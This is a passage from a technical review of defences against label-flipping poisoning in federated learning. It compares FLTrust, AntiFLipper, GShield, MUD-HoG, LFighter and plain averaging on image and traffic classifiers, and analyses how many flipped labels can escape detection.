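Rankings of aggregation rules under direct tampering are a poor guide to how the rules handle label flipping, because a rule can rank high by stopping a much cruder attack. The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, one developer's undated project page, ranks rules by their worst accuracy on MNIST. Multi-Krum scores 93.8%, Krum 90.9% and FedAvg 9.8%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Each of these results comes from a test in which malicious clients send random noise. In the experiments of Tolpegin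 and colleagues, by contrast, label flipping lowered FedAvg's overall accuracy by only a few points.

Results on different datasets are also hard to combine. Raj P V and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that studies use different datasets, ways of dividing them, attacks and measures of success, making it hard to judge the methods or their relevance to real systems. Nguyen and colleagues warn that MNIST in particular can make results look more general than they are, because its classes are balanced and easy to separate. In *AntiFLipper*'s 2025 tests, for example, multi-Krum did well on IID MNIST but badly on CIFAR-10.

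## Detectors that use trusted data, past rounds or other clients

A server that only compares clients with each other has to make an assumption about which ones are honest. Suppose six of ten clients push the model towards "dog" on certain pictures and four push it towards "cat". The server can't tell from the updates alone which group is right, but it can if it has a few correctly labelled pictures, even if most clients are malicious. A reference like this also helps when honest clients disagree because their data differ, since each client only has to resemble the reference, not the other clients.

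These detectors use a reference, which can be clean data, a record of earlier rounds, or clients' reports on how well the global model works for them. The server depends on that reference being correct.

### How FLTrust weights the clients

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a root dataset, a small set of examples with correct labels. About 100 examples may be enough, so a company can pay people to label them by hand. In every round, the server does the following:

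1. It trains a copy of the global model on the root dataset, in the same way as the clients train theirs. The result is the server update g_0.
2. For each client's update g_i, it computes the cosine similarity c_i with g_0.
3. It sets the client's trust score to s_i = max(0, c_i), so an update that points away from the server's gets no weight.
4. It rescales each update to the length of the server update: ḡ_i = (‖g_0‖ / ‖g_i‖) · g_i.
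5. It adds the weighted mean to the global model, with a global learning rate α:

new global model = old global model + α · Σ s_i ḡ_i / Σ s_i

Rescaling also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues argue are more likely to come from honest clients. Their argument fits label flipping, because honest clients have smaller errors once the model has learned the classes. The mean excludes the server update because the root dataset may not be representative, and the update's trust score of 1 would give it a lot of influence.

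In an example with two clients and two dimensions, the first number in each update measures progress on all other classes, and the second measures how far the update favours "dog" over "cat" on pictures of dogs.

| Sender | Update | Length | Cosine similarity | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | (4, 3) | 5 | – | – | – |
| Honest client | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.96 | (3, 4) | 77% |
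| Malicious client | (12, −9) | 15 | 0.28 | (4, −3) | 23% |

The plain mean of the two clients' updates is (9, −0.5), which moves the model slightly towards "cat". The FLTrust mean is about (3.2, 2.4), which moves it towards "dog". The malicious client keeps some weight because it trained correctly on all its other pictures. Its trust score would reach zero only if the flip dominated the update, as in (9, −12).

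Cao and colleagues prove that the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The bound grows roughly with √(number of parameters / size of the root dataset), so with thousands of parameters and 100 root examples it may be too loose to rule out a model that fails on a whole class. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one local training step per round, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

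In the FLTrust paper's tests, the method kept the error rate on one version of MNIST at 4% under every attack, including label flipping, the same as FedAvg's error rate without an attack. The error was also 4% when 60% of clients were malicious and optimised their updates against FLTrust. However, these error rates are over all ten digits, so they can hide a large drop in accuracy on one digit.

### The October 2026 experiment

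Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested FLTrust in place of FedAvg in their sketch experiment, in which malicious clients relabel circles as donuts. The model was MobileNetV4, an image classifier pretrained on photographs and then trained centrally on sketches. Ten clients, each with about 1,000 to 1,900 sketches from seven to ten classes, retrained its output layer for 50 rounds.

The root dataset had 100 sketches per class from the central training data. A provider that trained the starting model would already have such data, so FLTrust needs no extra labelling in this setting.

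They ran the experiment with five malicious shares. The clients held 1,381 circles for training in total.

| Malicious clients | Relabelled circles | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 31 (2.2%) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 888 (64.3%) | 12.6% | 0.8% | 34.3% | 19.0% |
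| 5 of 10 | 296 (21.4%) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 1,381 (100%) | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the malicious clients at random for each run, and some clients held far more circles than others. As a result, three malicious clients in one run relabelled three times as many circles as five did in another. An attacker who can choose which clients to take over would do best to pick those with many source-class examples.

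With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced the attack success rate from 63 in 500 test circles to 4 in 500, one more circle than without an attack. Every client had a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. Honest clients' scores averaged 0.413 and malicious clients' scores averaged 0.227, and this difference cut the malicious clients' combined weight from 34.3% to 19.0%.

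The reduction in weight may explain most of the result. If each client's circles count in proportion to its weight, the share of circles labelled "donut" falls from 64% under FedAvg to about 45% under FLTrust. This is below the 50% at which a simple classifier starts to predict the false label. The estimate ignores the rescaling of the updates and differences between clients within each group.

At these trust scores, malicious clients would hold more than half the weight once they made up about 65% of all clients, so FLTrust can tolerate a malicious majority, but not an arbitrarily large one.

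When all ten clients were malicious, the attack succeeded as completely as under FedAvg, though it took nine rounds instead of seven to reach a success rate of 80%. The mean weights clients by their relative trust scores, so ten clients with equally low scores each get a tenth of the weight. The average trust score was 0.230, compared with 0.384 without an attack. A server that recorded the average could treat a drop as a warning, but it would need a baseline, and a change in honest users' data could cause a similar drop.

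In this setup, FLTrust did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack (97.66%, against 97.62% for FedAvg), and the server's additional training lengthened a 50-round run by only about 6%.

For label flipping, however, the evidence is a single run. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting only once, and with one or five malicious clients the attack had already failed under FedAvg, so FLTrust had nothing to prevent. Their root sketches also came from the same distribution as the test sketches, which favours the defence. Their backdoor tests provide some further support, because FLTrust lowered the attack success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five.

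### Checking recall class by class

A server with clean data can also test each client's model on that data. If a client has relabelled its dog images as cats, the model it returns should have lower recall for dogs than a reference model, but about the same recall for horses or ships. This check identifies the source class as well as the client.

*Edge-Assisted Label-Flipping Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2024) moves the check to edge servers, which sit between the clients and a central cloud server. Each edge server compares a client's recall for every class with its own model's recall, and treats a large gap in one class as the sign of an attack. It can then discard the client's whole update ("Zero Tolerance"), or set the gradients for the flipped class to zero and keep the rest ("Zero Masking"). The paper reports faster and more accurate detection than cloud-based methods on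 three benchmark datasets.

Zero Masking may leave part of the attack in place, because a flip also changes the target row. If the server masks only the "dog" row, the "cat" row still contributes half of the output-layer shift.

The threshold for a suspicious gap depends on how many test images the server has. If a model recognises 80% of dogs, its measured recall has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points with 25 dog images and 4 with 100. With a small validation set, the server can therefore detect a client that has relabelled nearly all its dog images, but probably not one that has relabelled a few.

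Unequal data across clients are a bigger problem, because an honest client with no dog examples also returns a model with lower recall for dogs. Nothing in its training raises the "dog" logit. Zero Tolerance would discard everything this client has learned about other classes. Zero Masking would discard only its gradients for dogs, so a false alarm does less harm.

### AntiFLipper and the clients' own accuracy reports

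*AntiFLipper* needs no clean data on the server. Before training, each client measures the global model's accuracy on its own labels and sends the result with its update. If the model has learned mostly from honest clients, its predictions differ from the flipped labels, so malicious clients report lower accuracy.

With N clients, each starts with a trust value of 1/N. In every round, the server changes it by

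0.1 × (client's accuracy − average accuracy)²

adding this amount for clients above the average and subtracting it for those below. It then rescales all values to sum to 1 and uses them as weights in the mean. From the third round onwards, a value below 0.0005 counts as a violation. After six violations, which need not be consecutive, the server excludes the client permanently.

In the five-pair label swap described earlier, the server found every malicious client and excluded no honest ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It had found them all by round 9 to 11 on MNIST and by round 15 to 18 on CIFAR-10. On non-IID CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 68.2% over the run, compared with 64.6% for LFighter and 51.0% for FedAvg.

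The server's work took about 3 milliseconds per round on MNIST and 48 on CIFAR-10. The clients' work added an estimated 11% to the computation needed for training alone. When clients tested on a tenth of their data, the added computation fell to about 1%, and the global model's accuracy was similar or better.

This method easily detects a swap of all ten labels, because nearly every label on a malicious client is wrong. Relabelling one class is much harder to detect. Suppose 8 of 20 clients relabel their dogs as cats, a tenth of each client's pictures show dogs, and the global model recognises 80% of dogs and mistakes 10% for cats. The malicious clients then report an accuracy only 7 points lower than the honest ones. Their trust would take about 300 rounds to fall below the threshold, but the CIFAR-10 runs lasted 100, after which each malicious client would still have about two thirds of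 its original weight. The full swap might produce a gap of 65 points, which would bring trust below the threshold in about four rounds.

The method also fails if clients can misreport their accuracy. *AntiFLipper* assumes that a protected program on the client measures and reports accuracy, for example inside trusted hardware. An honest client with unusual data may report low accuracy in every round and be excluded. If malicious clients dominate the model, it learns the flipped labels, and honest clients then report lower accuracy than malicious ones.

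### GShield's attack-free rounds

*GShield* takes its reference from the first rounds of training, which it assumes to be free of attackers. In these "safe rounds", the server computes cosine similarities between the clients' output-layer gradients, splits the clients into two clusters with k-means and keeps the larger, denser one. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that cluster form the baseline. Afterwards, the server accepts a client only if

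|similarity − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a fixed cut-off. With z = 1.96, for example, the server would reject about 5% of honest updates even if the baseline were exactly right. The rule also rejects updates that are more similar than usual, so it can catch malicious clients that closely resemble one another.

The tests used 50 clients with non-IID data, and half of them took part in each round. The table shows source-class recall in per cent after five safe rounds, when 25% of clients were malicious. The first two datasets contain network traffic. FLAME, one of the methods compared, combines clustering with added noise.

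| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| EMNIST digits | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield did best on all four datasets, but its lead varied widely. The other methods also started with five rounds without attackers, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

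Some of the figures are less reliable than they appear in the table. On CIC-Darknet2020, the median's recall was 35% when 5% of clients were malicious and 80% when 10% were, so results on that dataset seem to vary a lot by chance. The paper's text also attributes some of the CIC-Darknet2020 figures to the other traffic dataset and claims an improvement of about 412% on Fashion-MNIST that its table does not support.

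A longer safe period did not reliably help. Going from 5 to 15 safe rounds raised GShield's recall on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 83.7% to 91.2% but lowered it on CIC-Darknet2020 from 76.8% to 62.3%, possibly because the similarity between honest updates changes as the model improves, while the baseline stays fixed.

*GShield* describes its method as needing no clean auxiliary data, but the safe rounds serve the same purpose. An attacker who joins at the start could corrupt the baseline. Clients that flip the same labels often form the denser cluster, so with enough of them, the server could learn its baseline from the malicious clients. An operator could avoid this by running the first rounds only with devices it controls, provided their data resemble those of later users.

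### Comparing clients with their own past

A server can also keep each client's earlier updates and look for patterns over time. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes FLDetector, which predicts each client's model from past models and flags the client if its actual model differs substantially from the prediction over several rounds.

FLDetector seems better suited to catching attackers who tamper with their updates than to catching label flipping. A client that flips the same labels in every round trains by the same procedure as an honest client, so its past may predict its next model equally well. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested FLDetector on other poisoning attacks and found that it often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, which the paper attributes to non-IID data. The paper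 proposes a competing method, FLForensics, and reports that it detects malicious clients near-perfectly.

Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, use history differently. Their detector, MUD-HoG, keeps two records per client: the average of its last three updates and the sum of all its updates so far. It works through the types of client in order:

1. It removes clients whose recent average points away from the median client's, with a cosine similarity below zero. These have probably reversed the sign of their updates.
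2. It clusters the remaining recent averages and removes the most distant outliers, which have probably added noise.
3. It splits the sums of the remaining clients into two clusters with k-means and treats the smaller cluster as label flippers.
4. Among the clients left over, it looks for honest ones with poor data, such as blurred images, and halves their weight.

The sum in step 3 helps for the same reason as FoolsGold's running totals. In the earlier example of updates with 10,000 coordinates, the flip adds about 0.3 standard deviations to the squared distance between an honest and a malicious client in one round, and about 2.8 after ten rounds of summing. But if an honest client always has more dog examples than the others, the resulting difference in its updates accumulates just as steadily, so a long history does not solve the problem of non-IID data.

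Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG with 40 clients and moderately non-IID data from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The server confirms an attacker only after flagging it in two consecutive rounds, so it could not confirm any before round 4. With 27.5% of clients malicious, MUD-HoG identified by round 5 on MNIST and round 6 on Fashion-MNIST the clients that relabelled a single class.

MUD-HoG reportedly copes with up to 47.5% malicious clients (19 of 40), but only 8 of those 19 flipped labels. The other 11 reversed their updates or added noise. If MUD-HoG's earlier steps removed those 11, k-means had to find 8 label flippers among the remaining 29 clients, or 28%. When 12.5% to 47.5% of clients were malicious, MUD-HoG's accuracy on MNIST was at most about 1.3 percentage points higher than that of multi-Krum, the next best method.

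The method assumes that malicious clients are in the minority and attack in every round. Like LFighter, it also excludes some clients when nobody has flipped labels. Every published test included at least three label flippers, so the results do not show how many honest clients it would exclude when there are none.

*Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing* (Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues, 2025) tested MUD-HoG on sensor data from metal printing, divided among five simulated factories. The factory with the least accurate local model relabelled 90% of its "Normal" examples as "No Powder", a type of fault. According to the paper, the attack reduced the global model's accuracy to 35.07%, and excluding that factory raised it to 98.05%.

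These results are hard to interpret. The paper also reports a weighted F1 score of 0.80 after the defence. This score combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the results weighted by class size. If fewer than 2% of predictions are wrong, the weighted score must be at least about 0.96, so the two figures can't describe the same predictions. The attacker was also the weakest factory, which made detection easier because its updates might have stood out even with correct labels.

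## Clients with unequal data, and when plain averaging does better

Most detectors compare a client's update with the other clients' updates, a trusted dataset or the client's own past updates. An honest client with unusual data can also fail this comparison. If the server excludes it, the model loses whatever it could have learned only from that client's data, and in some experiments this reduces accuracy more than the attack does.

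### Honest clients that resemble malicious ones

Suppose a model sorts clothes into ten classes and an attacker relabels shirts as coats, in a setting where people can disagree about what counts as a coat. For a typical shirt, the model gives "shirt" a probability of 0.80 and "coat" 0.10, and for a typical coat it gives the reverse. For all other clothes, it gives "shirt" and "coat" 0.0125 each. A client's bias gradient at the first local step is the average of p − y over its examples, where p is the model's predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label.

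| Client | Labelled "shirt" | Labelled "coat" | Error for "shirt" | Error for "coat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, relabels all shirts | 0% | 20% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Honest, no shirts | 0% | 10% | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Honest, no shirts, half coats | 0% | 50% | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Honest, coats that look like shirts | 10% | 10% | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Honest, shirts that look like coats | 10% | 10% | −0.07 | +0.07 |
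| Honest, annotators call half the shirts coats | 5% | 15% | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the two rows with look-alikes, the model gives the wrong class 0.80 and the correct one 0.10.

With this fairly accurate model, the client without shirts pushes "shirt" down only a fifth as hard as the malicious client. An untrained model assigns every class a probability of 0.10, so both clients have the same "shirt" error of +0.10. Missing classes are therefore most misleading early in training, especially for a detector that inspects only the source row.

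The client with many coats is harder to distinguish from the malicious one. Their weight gradients still differ, because the malicious client's contain the features of shirts labelled as coats, while the honest client's contain the features of real coats. This difference may be small if the model represents shirts and coats similarly.

Among unusually hard examples, coats that look like shirts produce almost the same gradient as the attack, including shirt-like features in the weight rows, while shirts that look like coats produce the opposite gradient. A detector based on direction could recognise the opposite gradient as harmless, but one based on size or distance might still flag it. Clients with unusual examples exist in ordinary data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the writers in FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, have distinct styles and contribute very different amounts of data.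 Excluding a writer with unusual handwriting removes the examples the model could have learned most from.

The client with different annotators sends the same update as an attacker who relabels the same half of his shirt pictures. Both run the same training program on the same pictures and labels, so analysing the updates cannot reveal intent, however many rounds the analysis covers. The server would need other information, such as the client's labelling instructions or a sample of its pictures.

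An operator that wants every client to use the same definition of a coat may not care why a client's labels differ. *GShield*, for example, is designed to remove low-quality updates as well as malicious ones. But a client can have good reasons to flip labels. *Poison to Detect* (2025) describes clients who do so to test whether the server is making the model overfit to their data. It warns that a server using Krum or the trimmed mean may flag or exclude these clients.

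### One class per client

Jebreel and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which each of 100 clients holds images of a single digit. Ten clients held sevens and ten held ones. Four of the ten clients with sevens relabelled them as ones.

In a plot of the source and target rows, the clients for each digit formed their own cluster, and the four malicious clients landed right beside the honest clients with ones. This is because, at the first step of an untrained model, a client with only ones and a client whose sevens are all labeled "1" have the same error, −0.9 for "1" and +0.1 for every other digit, and differ only in their features. Pushing "7" down isn't suspicious either, since the 90 clients without sevens do the same.

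LFighter's usual split into two clusters makes no sense when there are ten honest groups, so Jebreel and colleagues use a different procedure for this case:

1. For each client separately, the server finds the two output-layer rows with the largest norms and keeps only those.
2. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself. Two clients are enough for a cluster, and clients that fit nowhere are outliers.
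3. It averages the output-layer gradients in each cluster and finds the row with the largest norm, which should show the class that the cluster's clients claim to hold.
4. If two clusters point to the same class, it discards the smaller one.
5. It also discards all outliers and applies FedAvg to the rest.

In the test, the four malicious clients and the ten honest clients with ones both point to "1", so the server discards the smaller group, the four malicious clients. It keeps the six honest clients with sevens because no other cluster points to "7". So the procedure can work even if most clients with sevens are malicious, as long as there are fewer malicious clients than honest clients with ones.

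Jebreel and colleagues report no false positives in this test, but its data suited the procedure. Ten clients held each digit, so every honest client shared its digit with others. If only one client held a class, its update would be an outlier and the server would discard it. Honest clients could also form two clusters for one digit, for example if some people write a one as a single stroke and others add a base. The server would then discard the smaller cluster.

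The server must also determine whether the data are this unequal. Jebreel and colleagues suggest examining the shape of the clusters, asking clients which classes they hold, or checking the signs of their bias gradients. A malicious client could lie about its classes, and its gradient signs would show only the false label.

Other defences can handle such data badly, as the same test shows. The table reports the stability of recall for sevens, using the measure from the LFighter comparison, so lower values are better. The malicious share is presumably a share of the ten clients with sevens, since only they have any to relabel.

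| Malicious share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| Median | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.90 | 3.14 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.27 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 2.28 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.32 | 0.41 | 14.14 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| HDBSCAN procedure | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Plain averaging was steadier than the median, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum at every share of malicious clients above zero. Where multi-Krum's values are undefined, its recall for sevens was zero in every round.

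The median failed even without an attack. Only ten clients push the bias for "7" up, and the other 90 push it down, so the median value comes from a client that has no sevens. The same happens for every other digit, because the median treats the clients that have examples of a digit as outliers for that digit.

### Why plain averaging can have the smaller error

The 2024 paper by Jie Peng, Weiyu Li and colleagues, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, works out when this happens in general. It compares two distances, both measured from the honest clients' mean gradient:

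ξ = largest distance of any honest client's gradient

A = largest distance of any malicious client's gradient

Each is the largest value over all possible models. The more the honest clients' data differ, the larger ξ becomes.

Let δ be the malicious share. The plain mean of all gradients is

(1 − δ) · honest mean + δ · malicious mean

so its distance from the honest mean is δ times the distance between the two group means, and at most δA. A robust aggregator instead guarantees that its output lies within ρξ of the honest mean, where ρ is a constant that depends on the rule. Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can offer such a guarantee when half or more of the clients are malicious, and that ρ is always at least δ / (1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller.

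The guarantee for the mean is useful only if A is limited. A client that tampers with its update can make A arbitrarily large, leaving the mean with no protection, but a client that only flips labels can't. In softmax regression, each row of the gradient is an average of (p − y) · a, and p − y always lies between −1 and 1. If the features are non-negative, no row can be longer than the client's mean feature vector, so the whole gradient can be at most √K times as long as that vector for K classes. Two such gradients differ by at most twice that, which gives the limit of 2√K quoted earlier.

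The same limit applies to ξ. When every honest client holds one class that no other honest client has, ξ is also at least

(1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) × length of the longest mean feature vector

for R honest clients. With nine honest clients and ten classes, the first two factors come to 0.8. A can then be at most about eight times ξ, if the malicious clients' feature vectors are no longer than the honest ones'. In Peng and colleagues' experiments with one class per client, the two were close.

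The paper measures error as the squared length of the honest clients' mean gradient, averaged over training. It would be zero if the model stayed at a point where the honest clients' loss is flat. After long training, the remaining errors are:

robust aggregator: O(ρ²ξ²)

plain mean: O(δ²A²)

lower bound for any rule: Ω(δ² · min(A², ξ²))

O means "at most a constant times" and Ω means "at least a constant times". The lower bound covers every rule whose result doesn't depend on knowing which clients are honest.

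The two upper bounds have the same constants, so the mean has the better guarantee when δA is smaller than ρξ. If a tenth of clients are malicious, ρ is at least 0.125 for any rule, so the mean's guarantee is better whenever A is less than 1.25 times ξ. For particular rules, this range can be much wider. The paper's ρ for the trimmed mean is about 1.1 with ten clients, nine of them honest, so the mean's guarantee is better until A exceeds about 11 times ξ. These comparisons are between worst-case limits, and the actual errors could rank differently.

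When A and ξ are of the same order, the paper gives the following errors. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average, and centered clipping shortens updates far from a central point. The last two columns compare each error with the mean's, ignoring constants.

| Rule | Error | At δ = 0.1 | At δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | O(δ²ξ²) | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | O(δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)²) | 1.6 | 6.3 |
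| FABA | O(δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)²) | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centered clipping | O(δξ²) | 10 | 3.3 |

The mean's error matches the lower bound for any share of malicious clients. The trimmed mean's error grows without limit as that share approaches one half, and FABA's does so as it approaches one third.

The proof of the lower bound relies on the same problem as the example of annotators who disagree about coats. In a group of ten clients, nine label overshirts as shirts and one labels them as coats. In one scenario, the odd client is malicious. In the other, it is honest, and one of the nine is malicious but sends the same update as the other eight. The server receives the same updates in both scenarios, so it must produce the same model, but the honest clients' mean gradient differs. The model is therefore wrong in at least one scenario, whichever rule the server uses.

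The theory is limited to clients that send a gradient-like message after every step, whereas FedAvg clients train for many steps before they report. It also measures error across all classes together, so a small error doesn't rule out serious damage to one class.

### Peng and colleagues' experiments

The main experiments used ten clients. One was malicious and replaced label b with either 9 − b or the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. The models were softmax regression and a small network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

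With IID data, the mean was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression, and nearly all rules did well on the neural networks. With moderately unequal data, FABA and LFighter were the best for softmax regression, and FABA, LFighter and the mean were the best on CIFAR-10. With one class per client, the mean was the best in every case, though all rules did much worse than training without an attack.

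In that last experiment, each of the ten clients held one of the ten classes, so the malicious client had every example of its class and no honest client could correct the labels. No aggregation rule could therefore have taught the model that class. The mean did best because it kept more of the other classes, not because it protected the class under attack. LFighter's HDBSCAN procedure would probably not have helped, because it treats clients with unique classes as outliers.

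Peng and colleagues also used a parameter β to vary how unequal the clients' data were. At β = 5, the clients' class proportions are fairly similar, and at β = 0.01 most clients hold very few classes. The table shows the small network's overall accuracy (%) on MNIST when the malicious client flipped none of its labels and when it flipped all of them.

| β | Mean, no flips | LFighter, no flips | Trimmed mean, no flips | Mean, all flipped | LFighter, all flipped | Trimmed mean, all flipped |
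|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 94.7 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 94.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Without any flips, LFighter lost seven to nine points as the data became more unequal, while plain averaging lost nothing. LFighter always discards one of its two clusters, and a model that never learned one of the ten digits would lose about as much. When the malicious client flipped all its labels, LFighter usually did better than it had without an attack, presumably because it discarded the malicious client instead of an honest one.

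The table doesn't support a general preference for the mean. Under full flipping, LFighter beat the mean by 8 to 11 points at β between 0.1 and 0.03, and lost to it only at β = 0.01. With only 60% of the malicious client's labels flipped, the mean lost at most about one point at any β. The choice between them depends on how often the operator expects a strong attack and how unequal the clients' data are. The server can't measure ξ or A directly, because it would have to know which clients are honest.

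Few tests count the honest clients that a detector wrongly excludes, so accuracy is often the only evidence of these mistakes. The 2025 tests of FLAegis and *AntiFLipper* do count them, and found many false alarms for FLAegis and none for *AntiFLipper*. Neither test measured how many honest clients a detector would exclude while looking for a single flipped class in very unequal data.

### Attacks at realistic malicious shares

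The choice of rule matters less if an attacker controls very few clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that most experiments assume far too many malicious clients. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. The researchers considered up to 0.1% of clients realistic for attackers who poison data, and 0.01% for those who break into devices and tamper with updates.

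The experiments tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, not to damage one class. In each round, the server drew 50 of 34,000 clients for FEMNIST and 25 of 1,000 for CIFAR-10. A third dataset, Purchase, contains shopping records in 100 classes. Malicious clients flipped all their labels and enlarged their datasets with noisy copies of their examples. A larger dataset means more local steps and therefore a longer update.

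With 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase. For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction reports a fall from 83.4% to 81.4%, but a later section reports a loss of about five points. The losses are small partly because malicious clients rarely take part. At 0.1%, about 5% of FEMNIST rounds and 2.5% of CIFAR-10 rounds include one.

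Simple precautions reduced the damage further. Norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, kept the loss below one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Limiting how many examples each client can use was also effective. The attackers in the main tests each trained on 20,000 to 50,000 examples, while honest clients averaged about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

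Stronger aggregation rules could reduce accuracy more than the attack did. On CIFAR-10 without malicious clients, accuracy was 86.6% under plain averaging, 84.2% under the median and 46.9% under Krum. The median therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while the attack lowered it by 1.5 points under plain averaging.

However, Shejwalkar and colleagues used the best accuracy from any round, which makes attacks look weaker because a model can recover in rounds without malicious clients. An operator without clean test data wouldn't know which round was best.

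*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for tasks such as spam detection. Poisoning up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect on accuracy. Even when 40% of clients were malicious, the effect was minor if each poisoned only a quarter of its examples.

### Small overall losses and large losses in one class

Overall accuracy can hide an attack on a single class, as Tolpegin and colleagues found when they relabelled dogs as cats. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so a model with 83% accuracy would lose only about 1.3 points if it stopped recognising an average class altogether. A loss of "less than one point" could therefore hide most of the damage from a successful targeted attack.

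In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), two clients relabelled one class as another, and accuracy fell by just 0.06 percentage points from a baseline of 80.4%. The drop was too small to meet the paper's threshold for a successful attack, but the confusion matrix showed that the poisoning had worked.

This objection doesn't overturn the findings of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who explicitly studied untargeted attacks. If every client holds similar amounts of the source class, 0.1% of clients can flip only about 0.1% of its examples, which should have almost no effect. Rare classes are more vulnerable. Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients are malicious and only 15 honest clients have examples of some rare class. If each malicious client obtains as many examples as each of those 15 has and relabels them, 40% of that class's examples are mislabeled, although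 only 0.1% of clients are malicious.

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022) found that attacks did more damage to classes held by few clients. The attackers blocked honest clients' updates and tampered with others instead of flipping labels, so the result supports the argument only indirectly.

The realistic share of malicious participants also depends on the kind of federation. If ten hospitals or banks train a model together, one malicious participant makes up 10%, the share Peng and colleagues use in their main experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker would take over such an organisation, because professionals maintain its systems and contracts bind it to the others. But an honest organisation can send the same update as an attacker because its staff label borderline cases differently.

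## When the signature is weak or hidden

A server can find flipped labels only if it can read the updates and the flips change an update by more than updates from honest clients differ from each other. An attacker can keep the change small by relabelling only a few examples, and privacy protections can prevent the server from reading the updates.

### How many flips stand out from chance

Suppose each client holds 1,000 examples from the same distribution and computes one gradient over all of them. The bias gradient for the source class varies slightly between honest clients because their samples differ.

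The size of these differences is easy to calculate if the model is calibrated, meaning that of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.30, 30% really belong to the class. The error on one example then has a mean of zero and a variance of p(1 − p), and the average over n examples has a standard deviation of

spread = √(mean of p(1 − p) / n)

If the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.02, the spread is about 0.0045. Each flip adds 1/1,000, or 0.001. The table shows how often a detector would flag the client if its threshold for each entry is three spreads above the expected value.

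| Flipped labels | Shift | Shift in spreads | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.005 | 1.1 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.020 | 4.5 | 93% |
| 50 | 0.050 | 11.2 | almost 100% |

Five flips are almost undetectable, and twenty are easy to detect. The target entry falls by the same amount, but using both entries helps little. If the two vary equally, using both improves the ratio of shift to spread by at most about 40%, and by almost nothing when most of the model's mistakes are confusions between these two classes.

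The limit depends on the model and the amount of data. An untrained model with ten equally likely classes has a p(1 − p) of 0.09, so the spread doubles and twenty flips are only 2.1 spreads. With the earlier model and 10,000 examples, one spread is about 14 flips instead of 4.5, so a client with more data can hide more flips, though they make up a smaller share of its data. Non-IID data can hide far more. In the earlier clothing example, an honest client with no shirts in its data shifted its "shirt" entry by 0.02, as much as twenty flips would.

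### Whether undetectable doses do harm

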